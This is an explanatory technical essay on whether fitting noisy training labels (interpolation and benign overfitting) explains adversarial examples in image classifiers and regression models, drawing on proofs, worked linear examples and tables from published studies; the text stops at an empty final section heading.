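# Does interpolation theory explain adversarial examples in deep networks?

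## What are adversarial examples, and what must an explanation of them account for?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases involve image classifiers built from deep networks, which pass a picture through many layers of adjustable numbers (parameters) and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". A network can label new photographs about as well as a person does, yet change its answer when the pixels are altered too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers have known this for more than a decade and still disagree about the cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the origins of adversarial examples mysterious. One candidate explanation comes from interpolation theory, the mathematics of models that fit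 their training data exactly, including any errors in the data.

### An image, a radius and a score

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a 2012 image network, labelled correctly. For each one, they searched for a small change that would make the network label it "ostrich". The altered photographs looked the same as the originals. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

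An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x whose correct label is c. The attack succeeds if the network's top label for x + δ is not c and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation radius. A radius must be stated with a norm, which is a rule for measuring size. The max norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255 in the max norm, so the attacker may change every colour value by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale.

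Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Nobody can test every perturbation, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images still labelled correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, one model for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes instead of ten) scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, the standard battery of attacks, but 42.25% under a stronger attack. Networks without any defence do far worse. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and zero robust accuracy.

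### The discovery

Researchers attacked simpler classifiers before deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended the attack to nonlinear classifiers. Its method repeatedly changes a malicious input in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest, within a maximum distance of the original, until the label flips. It made a linear classifier label a handwritten "3" as a "7". Against linear detectors of malicious PDF files, adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough, and an attacker who could only train an imitation of the detector on 100 files did nearly as well. Also in 2013,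 Szegedy and colleagues found the effect in deep image networks and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

### Models that fit noise and still predict well

A model interpolates when it reproduces every label in its training set, including any wrong ones. Large networks can do this because they are overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the data. Many parameter settings then fit equally well, so fitting the data does not by itself determine which one the network ends up with.

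The model y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ can fit a single training example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, perfectly with infinitely many parameter vectors (θ₁, θ₂), including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The shortest is (1, 2), with length √5, and it is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In this example every change is a multiple of (1, 2), so a run that starts from (0, 0) ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, although the error measure doesn't reward short vectors. Researchers call such a preference the implicit bias of the training method.

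Large models often fit the noise in their training data exactly and still predict almost optimally on new inputs, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. Statistics textbooks long warned that such models would predict badly. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) identify two conditions for benign overfitting: an implicit bias, such as a preference for small norm, and data that suit that bias. Roughly, the inputs should vary a lot in a few directions and only a little in a great many others. The model can then use the many low-variance directions to fit the noise. Because an ordinary new input has almost no component in those directions, the fitted noise hardly affects the prediction.

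An attacker can alter an input in the directions where ordinary inputs barely vary. Hao and Zhang prove that, for the minimum-norm linear model, the ordinary error can shrink to zero while the adversarial risk grows without limit. Adversarial risk is the expected error when each test input is altered in the worst allowed way.

### The older explanation: many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had offered a simpler account that does not involve noise. A linear classifier computes the dot product w·x of its weights w and the input x, then compares it with a threshold. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the dot product by w·η. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, an attacker increases w·x most by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is εmn, where n is the number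 of coordinates and m is the average magnitude of the weights.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 coordinates. Suppose each weight has size 0.01, and let ε be 0.007, the radius at which Goodfellow and colleagues fooled the image network GoogLeNet. Changing one coordinate by ε shifts the weighted sum by 0.00007, and changing all of them so that their shifts add up moves it by about 10.5. If each coordinate moves up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03. By choosing the signs, the attacker therefore produces a shift nearly 400 times larger than random noise of the same size typically does.

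For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the network's training error with respect to the input, and changed each input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a single step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a step with a large ε of 0.25 raised a linear classifier's error in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and a deep network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. An attack this crude should not work on a network whose output varies erratically between neighbouring inputs, so they took its success as evidence that networks are too linear.

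The arithmetic is right but incomplete, because the original total w·x also has n terms, as Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. If weights and pixels keep the same statistics as images get bigger, w·x grows in proportion to the attacker's 10.5, and the ratio between them stays the same. Tanay and Griffin enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a Euclidean perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels gave the attacker no advantage.

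They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has random pixels on the left, and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would be undecided about that image too.

A linear classifier is fragile, then, when it has weight that does little to separate the classes but that an attacker can still use. Tanay and Griffin describe this as a boundary tilted along a direction in which the data barely vary. In one calculation, the variance along that direction is a millionth of the variance across it. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs but leaves nearly all inputs very close to the boundary. They found that such tilting appears when a classifier has too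 little regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and overfits. This is close to the interpolation account, in which the extra weight comes from stored noise.

Deep networks also provide more direct evidence against Goodfellow's hypothesis. Many of them compute piecewise linear functions, and on a strict reading of the hypothesis, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them on different pieces, with more boundaries between pieces along the attack direction than along a random one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that less linear classifiers are no more robust. These findings refute the strict version. A looser version is still plausible, since neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes and the one-step attack does work. But it describes only how small changes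 accumulate, not why training produces the weights it does.

### What any explanation has to fit

The perturbations are small, and their direction matters much more than their size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. This made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Tailored perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

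Almost every input has an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues found one for each image they tried, in every network they studied. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of zero, which means it classifies no image in the test set correctly under attack. An explanation must therefore cover more than unusual images or images that were already near a decision boundary.

A single perturbation can also work on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed one fixed pattern per network from 10,000 training images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. Each pattern changed no pixel value by more than 10, in images whose brightest value is typically about 250. Depending on the network, adding the pattern changed the label on 78% to 94% of 50,000 images not used to compute it. Even a pattern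 computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of the labels for GoogLeNet. Much of the weakness is therefore common to the whole input space.

Perturbations also transfer between models. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal patterns for one of six architectures and tried them on the other five, the patterns changed between 39% and 74% of labels. An earlier experiment by Szegedy and colleagues is harder for any theory based on label noise to explain. They split the MNIST training digits into two non-overlapping halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations made for the first network, scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, gave the second an error rate of 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. Neither network was trained on the other's mislabelled digits, so memorised label errors cannot be what they share. But the error rate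 was 98% for a network of a different shape trained on the *same* half as the first. Common training data clearly increases transfer, and label noise could be part of the reason.

Finally, some classifiers are more robust than others. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 98 CIFAR-10 models built with adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered in the worst allowed way instead of on the originals. Their robust accuracy at radius 8/255 averages 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered images. On average, the models lose about 7.6 points of ordinary accuracy compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images at around 90%, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label,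 so 100% is not the right target. Still, the rise from zero to 75% on the same task means that much of the fragility comes from how people train networks and not from the images alone.

### Three things "explains" can mean

The sentence "interpolation explains adversarial examples" can make three claims, and they need different evidence.

- **Sufficiency.** In at least one precisely defined model, fitting noisy data exactly produces fragility. A proof settles this, and Hao and Zhang have one for minimum-norm linear regression. They add that the same model is robust if the training data contain no noise, so within that model the noise is what does the damage.
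- **Necessity.** Without interpolation there is no fragility. One counterexample is enough to refute this, and the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues already contained some. A linear classifier that got 6.7% of its own MNIST training digits wrong, and so was not interpolating, fell to zero accuracy under an average distortion of 0.062. Two networks that fit the training digits perfectly needed 0.058 and 0.065.
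- **Main cause.** Most of the fragility that researchers measure in deep networks comes from fitting noise. Theorems about linear models cannot establish this, and a few fragile models that do not interpolate cannot refute it. If it is true, deep networks that learn from clean labels, or that stop training before they fit the wrong ones, should be much harder to fool. Fitted noise would also have to produce perturbations that work across thousands of images and carry over to networks with different training data.

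## How can a linear model fit noise, predict well and still be fragile?

Hao and Zhang prove that fitting noise can be enough to make a model fragile. Their proof is for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. They assume that each training label is x·θ plus random noise, where x is the input, θ is the true weight vector, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Training on n examples produces a fitted vector θ̂. Its ordinary error, called standard risk, is the average squared difference between x·θ̂ and x·θ on new inputs. This excludes the noise in new labels, which no model could predict.

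### Fragility depends on the length of the fitted vector

An attacker may add to the input any perturbation δ with Euclidean length at most α. The correct answer remains x·θ, but the model now predicts (x + δ)·θ̂. Let e be the model's error on the unaltered input, x·θ̂ − x·θ. The perturbation adds δ·θ̂ to that error. The largest value this can take is α‖θ̂‖, where ‖θ̂‖ is the length of the fitted vector, and the attacker reaches it by pointing δ along θ̂. If e is negative, the attacker points δ the other way. The worst squared error is therefore

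(|e| + α‖θ̂‖)² = e² + 2α‖θ̂‖|e| + α²‖θ̂‖².

The middle term is never negative, and it never exceeds the sum of the other two, because 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any two numbers. Averaging over inputs gives

ordinary error + α²‖θ̂‖² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2 × (ordinary error + α²‖θ̂‖²).

If a model predicts well, its ordinary error is close to zero, and the length of θ̂ determines how much an attack can increase its error. Even the true function has an adversarial error of α²‖θ‖² under this definition, so the model is much more fragile than the true function only if θ̂ is much longer than θ.

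Measuring the perturbation in a different norm changes only how the size of θ̂ is measured. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula, which replaces ‖θ̂‖ with the dual of the attacker's norm, applied to θ̂. If the attacker has a limit on the change to each coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the quantity mn in the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that many tiny changes add up.

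### A thousand noisy labels and a million faint coordinates

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. Each input has one signal coordinate, with variance 1 and true weight 1, and a tail of one million other coordinates, each with variance 0.00001 and true weight zero. The label noise has variance 0.25, so a typical label is off by about 0.5. *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings* (Bartlett, 2022) uses the same kind of design, with a few strong directions and a long flat tail, to illustrate when overfitting is benign.

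One signal coordinate cannot reproduce 1,000 random errors, so a model that fits every label has to use the tail. The squared length of an input's tail is about 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10. The dot product of two different inputs' tails is typically only about 0.00001 × √1,000,000 = 0.01, because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The tails of the training inputs are therefore almost at right angles to one another.

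This makes the label noise easy to fit. Suppose the noise in one label is 0.5. Adding 0.5/10 times that example's tail to the weights changes the prediction on that example by exactly 0.5, and on any other example by only about 0.0005. Doing the same for all 1,000 examples, with small corrections for the overlaps, fits every label. The minimum-norm interpolator has almost exactly this form.

Each stored piece has a squared length of (noise)²/10, which averages 0.025. The pieces are nearly at right angles to one another, so their squared lengths add up to about 25 for 1,000 examples. In general, the total is nσ²/(pλ), where n is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise, p is the number of tail coordinates and λ is the variance of each coordinate.

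On a new input, these weights add only λ × 25 = 0.00025 (in general, nσ²/p) to the ordinary error. The signal coordinate adds slightly more, because its fitted weight is about 0.99 instead of 1 and has a random error of about 0.016. The total is roughly 0.0006, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

The same weights matter a great deal under attack. The whole fitted vector has a squared length of about 26, so an attack of radius 0.5 adds 0.25 × 26 = 6.5 to the squared error, and the middle term of the formula adds another 0.1. The same attack on the true function adds 0.25. The attacker moves the model's prediction by about 2.5, while the correct answers have a standard deviation of only 1.

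The attack changes a typical tail coordinate by 0.0005, about a sixth of that coordinate's usual standard deviation. A random perturbation of the same length would shift the prediction by about 0.0025, a thousandth of the attack's effect. Even the input's own tail, which is six times as long as the perturbation, typically shifts the prediction by only 0.016, because its direction is unrelated to θ̂. An attacker does even better when the limit is on each coordinate instead of on total length. The absolute weights sum to about 4,000, so changing every coordinate by 0.00025 moves the prediction by 1.

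### Why accurate prediction forces the vector to be long

The model could store the same noise with smaller weights if the tail coordinates varied more, according to the formula nσ²/(pλ). But it could then also use the tail to fit the signal. In the example, fitting the signal through its own coordinate takes a weight vector of squared length 1, while fitting it through the tail would take about n/(pλ) = 100. The minimum-norm solution therefore relies almost entirely on the signal coordinate and gives it a weight of about n/(n + pλ). As the total tail variance pλ approaches n, that weight falls and the model recovers less of the signal.

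The following table varies the tail variance and keeps everything else the same.

| Variance of each tail coordinate | Total tail variance | Weight on the signal | Ordinary error | Squared length of θ̂ | Adversarial risk at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 2,501 | 626 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.0006 | 26 | 6.6 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
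| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The two most accurate models are also the two most fragile. At the other extreme, every direction varies as much as the signal does. The interpolator then has a short weight vector but has learned almost nothing, and Bartlett describes it as "a low variance estimate of 0".

The same conflict appears in the general theory. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm interpolator predicts almost optimally. They sort the directions of the input space by variance, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and define two "effective ranks" for the tail that remains after the k largest:

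- r_k is the sum of the tail variances divided by the largest of them.
- R_k is the square of that sum divided by the sum of the squared variances.

The effective ranks r_k and R_k both measure how many directions of comparable variance the tail contains, and both equal the number of tail directions when the tail is flat. The theorem splits the directions at k*, the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Up to constant factors, noise adds σ²(k*/n + n/R) to the ordinary error, where R is R_k at k = k*. In the example, k* is 1 and R is one million, so the formula gives 0.0005, close to the direct calculation.

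Benign overfitting therefore requires k* to be small and R to be large compared with n. The sum of the variances must also be small compared with n, because otherwise the model shrinks the signal too much. This last requirement causes the fragility, since the stored noise is a vector whose squared length is about nσ² divided by the total tail variance. The vector is long when that total is small compared with n.

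Hao and Zhang turn this into a theorem about growing data sets. They assume that the inputs are combinations of independent components without extreme values, and they average over the signs of the true weights. Their Theorem 1 has two main conditions:

- Overfitting is benign. The tail holds a vanishing part of the signal, the shrinkage of the signal vanishes, and both k*/n and n/R go to zero.
- The noise variance σ² becomes arbitrarily large compared with a threshold, the total tail variance divided by n.

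Then, with probability approaching one, the minimum-norm interpolator's ordinary error goes to zero, while its adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed perturbation radius above zero. Hao and Zhang also prove a version for a kernel model of very wide two-layer networks.

In the worked example, the threshold is 10/1,000 = 0.01. The noise variance of 0.25 is 25 times as large, and the squared length of the stored noise is also 25. The second condition is therefore equivalent to the stored noise growing without limit. Noise of constant variance satisfies this condition if some strong direction carries a fixed amount of signal, because benign overfitting then makes the threshold approach zero.

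The length can diverge even if the noise fades as the data grow. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, the noise variance shrinks as n^(−1/4) and the threshold shrinks as n^(−1/2), so their lower bound on the squared length grows as n^(1/4). At that rate, ten thousand times as much data raises the bound only tenfold. We therefore can't infer from divergence in the limit how fragile a model is at a given size. We have to calculate the length, as in the table.

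### Other norms and other interpolators

Gradient descent naturally favours the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, but other training methods favour other norms. In some settings Adam, a popular method for training deep networks, picks the solution whose largest single weight is smallest. Barzilai and Shamir analyse interpolators that minimise a wide range of norms in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026). They find that the part of the solution that fits the noise has a norm of about σ√n/κ, where κ is the typical size of an input's tail in the dual norm. Learning the signal requires n to be much larger than κ², which again forces that norm up. They study only ordinary prediction, but their result, combined with the formula from Ribeiro and colleagues, implies the same fragility against an attacker whose perturbations are limited in the dual norm.

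*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that results about particular interpolators don't rule out a safer one.

Choosing a different linear model that fits the same labels doesn't prevent this fragility to Euclidean attacks. Its weight vector has at least as large a norm as that of the minimum-norm interpolator, so its adversarial risk diverges too.

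Nonlinear models can fit noise without this harm, which is why the caution in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) matters. Consider a rule that fits all the noise by returning the noisy training label in a tiny neighbourhood of each training input, and copies the true function everywhere else. In the worked example, a new input lies at least about 4.5 from every training input, so an attacker who can move it by at most 0.5 cannot reach any of those neighbourhoods. The attack adds 0.25 to the error, the same as for the true function. Fitting noise is therefore harmful here because a linear model has to store the noise in weights that affect every prediction.

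### Trading accuracy for a shorter vector

The obvious remedy is ridge regression, which stops the model from fitting the labels exactly by minimising the average squared training error plus a penalty times ‖θ̂‖². In the worked example, a penalty of 0.09 reduces the squared length from 26 to 1.1 and the adversarial risk from 6.6 to about 0.36, not far above the true function's 0.25. The ordinary error rises from 0.0006 to 0.0085, which is still small but 14 times the interpolator's error.

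Hao and Zhang's Theorem 2 describes this trade-off in general. For any positive penalty, they add two quantities:

- the ridge model's ordinary error, divided by ‖θ‖² times the interpolator's ordinary error;
- the ridge model's adversarial risk, divided by α².

Under the theorem's conditions, the sum goes to infinity as the data grow. If a ridge model's adversarial risk stays bounded, the ratio of its error to the interpolator's must therefore go to infinity. But the interpolator's error goes to zero, so the ridge model's error can also go to zero, only more slowly. Hao and Zhang's summary, that the two risks cannot both be small, is therefore stronger than the theorem.

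The theorem also assumes more than Theorem 1. The variances and the true weights must both decline slowly from one direction to the next, so that weak directions still carry useful signal, and the noise must not be strong enough to hide that signal. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that if either declines quickly, a model can use only the few strongest directions and be both accurate and robust.

The worked example is one such case. Ordinary regression on the signal coordinate alone has an error of σ²/n = 0.00025 and an adversarial risk of about 0.26, both lower than the interpolator's. Hao and Zhang reply that practitioners rarely know enough about the variances to choose where to cut. That is a fair point about practice, but the trade-off is then a limit on ridge regression in problems with widely spread signal, and other linear methods could still do better.

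### What happens without noise

Hao and Zhang blame label noise for the fragility because, without it, the minimum-norm interpolator cannot be longer than the true vector θ. When the labels contain no noise, both vectors give the same output on every training input, so their difference is at right angles to those inputs. The interpolator is a combination of the training inputs, since any other component would add length without improving the fit. It is therefore the projection of θ onto the space that the training inputs span, and a projection never lengthens a vector. In the worked example, removing the noise reduces the interpolator's squared length from 26 to 0.99.

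*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. It derives exact limits for the risk and finds that ridge regression with a positive penalty is more robust than exact fitting. The paper also studies linear regression with noiseless labels, but its inputs vary equally in all directions, and the number of coordinates d grows in proportion to n. The attacker may use only perturbations at right angles to θ, which leave the correct answer unchanged, so the true function has an adversarial risk of zero.

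With four times as many coordinates as examples and a true vector θ of length 1, the interpolator has an ordinary error of 0.75 and a squared length of 0.25. Of that squared length, 0.19 is at right angles to θ, where the attacker can use it. For a radius of 0.4, their formula gives an adversarial risk of 1.02, slightly worse than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero. A ridge penalty of 3 raises the ordinary error to 0.81 but cuts the part at right angles to 0.06, and the adversarial risk falls to 0.96. Mistakes along θ and at right angles to it count equally toward ordinary error. Under attack, mistakes at right angles count more, so reducing them can lower the adversarial risk even if the error along θ grows.

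The two results are compatible. The interpolator in this calculation is only half as long as the true vector, so its length is bounded, as Hao and Zhang's argument requires. But it isn't the most robust model available, which is the standard Donhauser and colleagues apply. The effects also differ greatly in size. The ridge penalty lowers the adversarial risk by about 6%, whereas the noise in the worked example raised it to about 26 times that of the true function. The interpolator in the noiseless case also has an ordinary error of 0.75, so it predicts badly even without an attacker and is not an example of benign overfitting.

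Donhauser and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 examples with 8,000 coordinates each, using adversarial training that changed each coordinate by at most 0.1. Without a penalty, training to convergence produces the classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest perturbed training example. This classifier had a higher adversarial risk than one trained with a ridge penalty, even though all the labels were correct, which is hard to reconcile with the view that noise is to blame.

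Donhauser and colleagues then flipped some of the training labels. Moderate amounts of this noise made the classifier trained without a penalty more robust. In this setting, the harm had come from fitting the training data too closely. With enough wrong labels, no linear classifier can fit all the perturbed examples, so training no longer ends at the solution that had done badly. A well-chosen ridge penalty worked better still, and Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend adding wrong labels.

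They saw a similar effect in small neural networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 3s. To remove doubtful images, they first trained three networks of different widths and discarded every image that took at least one of them more than 100 passes through the data to fit. Networks trained on 2,000 of the remaining images were more robust if training stopped early than if it ran to the end. Some of the remaining labels may still be wrong, but this filtering leaves little label noise for the networks to fit.

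## Does fitting wrong labels make deep networks fragile?

A deep network is more flexible than a linear model and might confine the effect of each wrong label to a small region, so we can't use the linear proofs to predict how fragile it will be. Some results also apply to deep networks because they hold for every model that fits its training labels.

### A wrong label nearby

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) gives the basic argument. Suppose a fixed share of the training labels, chosen at random, is wrong. As the training set grows, mislabeled points appear close to every input, and a model that fits them gives a wrong answer at each one. These errors can still make up a tiny share of the input space, so ordinary accuracy hardly suffers, but an attacker who searches for an error near a given input will find one. This matches what researchers see in real networks.

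One model that Belkin and colleagues analyse divides the input space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training inputs at the corners, and interpolates linearly between the corner labels. If one corner has a wrong label, the model errs wherever that corner has more than half the weight in the interpolation. In 20 dimensions, this region is only about a millionth of the simplex's volume, but it extends halfway along every edge from that corner.

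Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, calculated how much training data is enough to make a model that fits wrong labels vulnerable to attack. Suppose the inputs fall into 100 equally likely clusters, each a ball of radius ρ that contains only one class, and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. With about 18,400 training examples, there is at least a 99% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled example. An attacker who can move an input by up to 2ρ can reach that example from anywhere in the cluster, so the adversarial risk (here, the share of inputs that can be attacked successfully) is 100%. In general, let N balls hold a share c₁ of all inputs, with each ball holding at least c₂/N, and let η be the share of wrong labels. Then, with (N/ηc₂) × ln(N/q) training examples, the adversarial risk is at least c₁ with probability at least 1 − q.

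Real data may not form clusters that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) removed that assumption in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. If N balls of radius ρ/2 cover all the inputs, then with (8N/η) × ln(2N/q) training examples, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least a quarter at radius ρ. Some of the balls may be too sparse to receive a wrong label, but Paleka and Sanyal show that enough of the inputs always lie in balls that do receive one.

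### What exact fitting costs in regression

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, by Peng and Yang, works out the cost when a model predicts a number and noise shifts every label a little. The paper asks how low an adversarial risk the best interpolating method can guarantee for all true functions of a given smoothness, which statisticians call the minimax risk. The inputs fill a d-dimensional unit cube without leaving any region empty. There are n training examples, and the model must come within a tolerance t of every label. If the true function has smoothness β of at least 1 (roughly, its number of derivatives), the risk under an attack of radius r is, up to constant factors,

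r² + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + the average of max (|ξ| − t)².

The first term reflects how much the true function can change within the attack radius, and the second is the usual error from learning from n examples. Both apply to every method, and the third also applies to models that fit noise. In the third term, ξ is the noise in a training label, and the maximum is over the training inputs in the attack ball (those within r of the input under attack). Noise smaller than t counts as zero. This term arises because the attacker can move the input onto the noisiest training input in the ball, where the model has to come within t of the noisy label.

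The largest of 50,000 normally distributed errors is typically between four and five standard deviations. If t is larger than that (in general, larger than a constant times √log n), the third term is negligible, but then the model need not fit the noise at all. Tolerances that grow more slowly than √log n help little. If t stays bounded as the data grow, the result depends on nrᵈ, which is roughly the number of training inputs in the attack ball:

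- While nrᵈ is well below one, the third term is about nrᵈ.
- Once nrᵈ reaches one, the risk no longer goes to zero, however much data there is.
- When nrᵈ exceeds a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nrᵈ), and the model eventually does worse than one that always predicts zero.

Peng and Yang call this a curse of sample size. If the attack radius stays the same, adding training data puts more mislabeled points within the attacker's reach.

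The theory was tested on simulated data with a single input coordinate between −2 and 2 and label noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the median errors for 80 training examples when the true function is x³ − x.

| Method | How closely it fits the labels | Error without attack | Error at radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | Smooths over the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, changed only at the training inputs | To within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
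| The same, changed only at the training inputs | To within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exactly | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with minimum-norm weights | Exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three models differ at no more than 80 points, so they have the same error on ordinary inputs. Under attack, the third model's error is three times the first's, because the ball within which the attacker can move an input contains about two training inputs on average. The network is a poor example of benign overfitting because it predicts badly even without an attacker.

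The curse of sample size also appears. For a different true function and an attack radius of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples reduced the smooth method's error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121, but raised the error of the singular-kernel method, which fits every label, from 1.233 to 2.246.

Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of 300 cars from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the ordinary error on cars outside the training set rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. The adversarial risk at radius 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042, although the second figure has a standard error of 1.2. The adversarial risk was lowest after about 20 passes, slightly before the ordinary error was. Continued training did less harm with seven input coordinates instead of two. The theory predicts this,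 because nrᵈ reaches one at a radius of 0.06 for two coordinates and 0.44 for seven.

A radius of 0.1 is a tenth of each coordinate's range, which is a considerable change in a car's weight. Some of the adversarial risk at the 30th pass is therefore unavoidable, because a much heavier car does use more fuel. The increase in risk after the 30th pass is better evidence that fitting did harm.

### Is there a wrong label within reach?

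These results all need a noisy training point inside the attack ball, and in high dimensions the ball is usually empty. If 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 coordinates, were spread over the whole cube, nrᵈ would reach one at a radius of about 0.996, which would let the attacker replace nearly the whole image. Paleka and Sanyal did a similar calculation for their own theorem and found that, for MNIST digits and a radius of 0.2, it would need about 10^784 training examples, while MNIST has 60,000.

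For some kinds of data, even a better proof can't reduce that number. Paleka and Sanyal consider inputs spread evenly over the surface of a d-dimensional sphere. Their classifier returns the noisy label at each training input and the correct answer everywhere else. It can fit 1.01ᵈ examples, or about 19 trillion when d is 3,072, with any rate of label noise below 100%. Its adversarial risk at any Euclidean radius below a quarter still goes to zero as d grows.

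However, photographs don't fill the cube or the sphere, and they could be much closer together than random points. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the max-norm distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest such distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes.

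| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance to a different label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | 3.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 45 |

The only exceptions that Yang and colleagues report are a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

They presented these figures as distances between classes, but the figures are also relevant to wrong labels, because the measurements use the dataset's labels, including any that are wrong. If a photograph of a cat had the training label "dog" and lay close to a test photograph of a cat, the pair would show up as a small distance. In CIFAR-10, no test image has a differently labelled training image within seven times the usual attack radius. The argument that holds for every interpolator therefore can't explain why networks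 trained on the standard labels fail at the usual attack radius.

Yang and colleagues also prove that such separation makes robustness possible. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is accurate and robust to any attack of radius r. But finding the nearest class requires the location of every possible image of each class. With only the training images, the classifier becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, and *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) warns that separation isn't enough for such a rule, because an image can lie closer to another class than to other images of its own class.

 

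*Adversarial Feature Alignment* calls this a misalignment problem. Separated classes show that a robust classifier exists, not that training will find it.

The linear mechanism works without a noisy training point nearby, because the weights contain the noise from every label and an attacker can use it at any input. In the worked example with a million faint coordinates, the attack succeeded although no training input was within its radius. If fitted noise makes deep networks fragile at the usual radii, it must do so through a similar effect that reaches inputs far from the mislabelled images.

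### Networks trained on random labels

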